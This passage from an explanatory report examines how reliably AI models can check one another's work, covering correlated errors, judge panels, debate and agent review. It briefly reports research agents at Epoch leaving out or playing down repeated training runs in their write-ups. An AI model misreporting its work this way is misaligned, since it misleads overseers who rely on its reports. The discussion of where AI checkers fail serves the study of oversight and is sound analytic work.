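Now suppose that 15% of errors are invisible to every such model, perhaps because all of them learned the same misconception. Each checker still misses 20 of every 100 errors, so it misses 5 of the 85 visible ones, or about 5.9%. Two checkers both miss 0.059² of the visible errors, which is about 0.3% of all errors. With the invisible 15%, a total of 15.3% escape both.

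| Checkers | Errors that escape if misses are independent | Errors that escape if 15% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.02% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.00% |

Adding more of these checkers cannot bring the share below 15%, and it increases false alarms. If each checker flags 10% of correct outputs, independently of the others, and one flag is enough to hold an output back, two checkers hold back 19% of correct outputs and five hold back 41%.

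### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. More worryingly, accurate models had more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives to each option. Kim and colleagues showed that when an AI judge marks other models' answers against its own, it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer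 whenever it would have made the same mistake.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. A company that uses one model to check another also needs to know how often both are wrong at once. For two checkers with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share of errors that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this correlation in 15 open models that judged whether statements were true, and it averaged about 0.25 for the models' written answers. With miss rates of 20%, 8% of errors would then escape both checkers, twice as many as if they were independent. The invented 15.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, so it is a pessimistic example.

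Choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the activity in another way. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than its family. A company is therefore probably better off with the most accurate second model it can get than with a less accurate one from another developer.

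Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method can't detect errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and well-trained models make mostly that kind of error.

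### Panels, debates and teams of agents

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key, which makes this closer to qualitative judgement than a mathematics test. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

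$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6. The paper's corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 over three sets of questions, which supports the idea that people's errors are more varied.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the first set, about the same as its best member, and did worse than its best member on the other two. This comparison slightly understates the value of a panel, because a user has to choose a judge before knowing which is best. The average member was right only about 67.5% of the time on the first set, so the panel protected against a poor choice. But when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A company that releases everything its panel approves unanimously would let those errors through.

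Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often an entire panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this and measured the failure rate directly. If every model is wrong about a question, neither a vote nor a program that picks the most suitable model for each question can recover the right answer. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 5.2% of mathematics problems, 7.9% of a set of programming tasks and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options. The mathematics figure rests on 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key could account for some of those failures. Chen measured whether models could produce the right answer, but a model that can't solve a problem may still notice a flaw in someone else's solution.

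In a debate, models argue for different answers, and sometimes a judge decides between them. Ideally, an opponent points to the weakest step, so the judge has to examine only that. This should work when a flaw is easy to confirm once found, as with the counterexample to the false lemma. However, Chen's limit also applies to any debate that ends with one of the models' original answers. Debate can also do worse than simple voting, as Huang and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. Debaters have no reason to challenge an assumption they share. If both assume that recent accidents matter most, they will argue about which junction to repaint and never mention the school route.

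Agents already review one another's work, as in the Fermat proof, the current Remote Labor Index tests and the software company that He and colleagues studied. In the index's tests, most of the freelance work was still unacceptable after a critic agent had reviewed it.

In Anthropic's example, the successful reviewer did a calculation that the other skipped. In Liu and Gao's experiment, the model caught more of the tool's mistakes when it checked each claim against the code. This suggests that a reviewing model should do something the first model didn't, such as run the program, open the source document or work through a test case. Asking it to read the same text and give an opinion probably adds much less, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

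### Which errors machines can check alone

Errors of execution are the easiest to hand over to tools. Tests and proof checkers already find many of them faster and more reliably than people do, if someone has specified the right result. A model can write the tests too, but it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test. The row count in the accident example works because it doesn't depend on the date format the agent assumes.

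An agent can correct false statements by searching if there is an authoritative record. For example, it can check the town's population against the census table without human help. Searching is much less reliable if the only sources are web pages that may have copied the figure from one another. Models may also be too quick to accept a source that confirms what they wrote, as they were with the static analyser's reassuring results.

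A program can expose much misreporting by comparing an agent's account with a log that the agent can't edit. For example, counting near-identical training runs would have exposed the repeats that Epoch's research agents left out or played down. It takes more judgement to decide whether a write-up that mentions the repeats in passing is misleading.

None of these checks reliably catches poor judgement. A second model may suggest an option that the first overlooked, and a panel of models may be good enough where mistakes do little harm. To find out whether it is, a company has to compare the panel's verdicts with those of its own experts on a random sample of work, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the models or the kind of work. Sometimes the company can measure the result directly instead of using an expert reviewer, for example by showing readers two versions of a chart and asking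 what each one means, but the information still comes from people.
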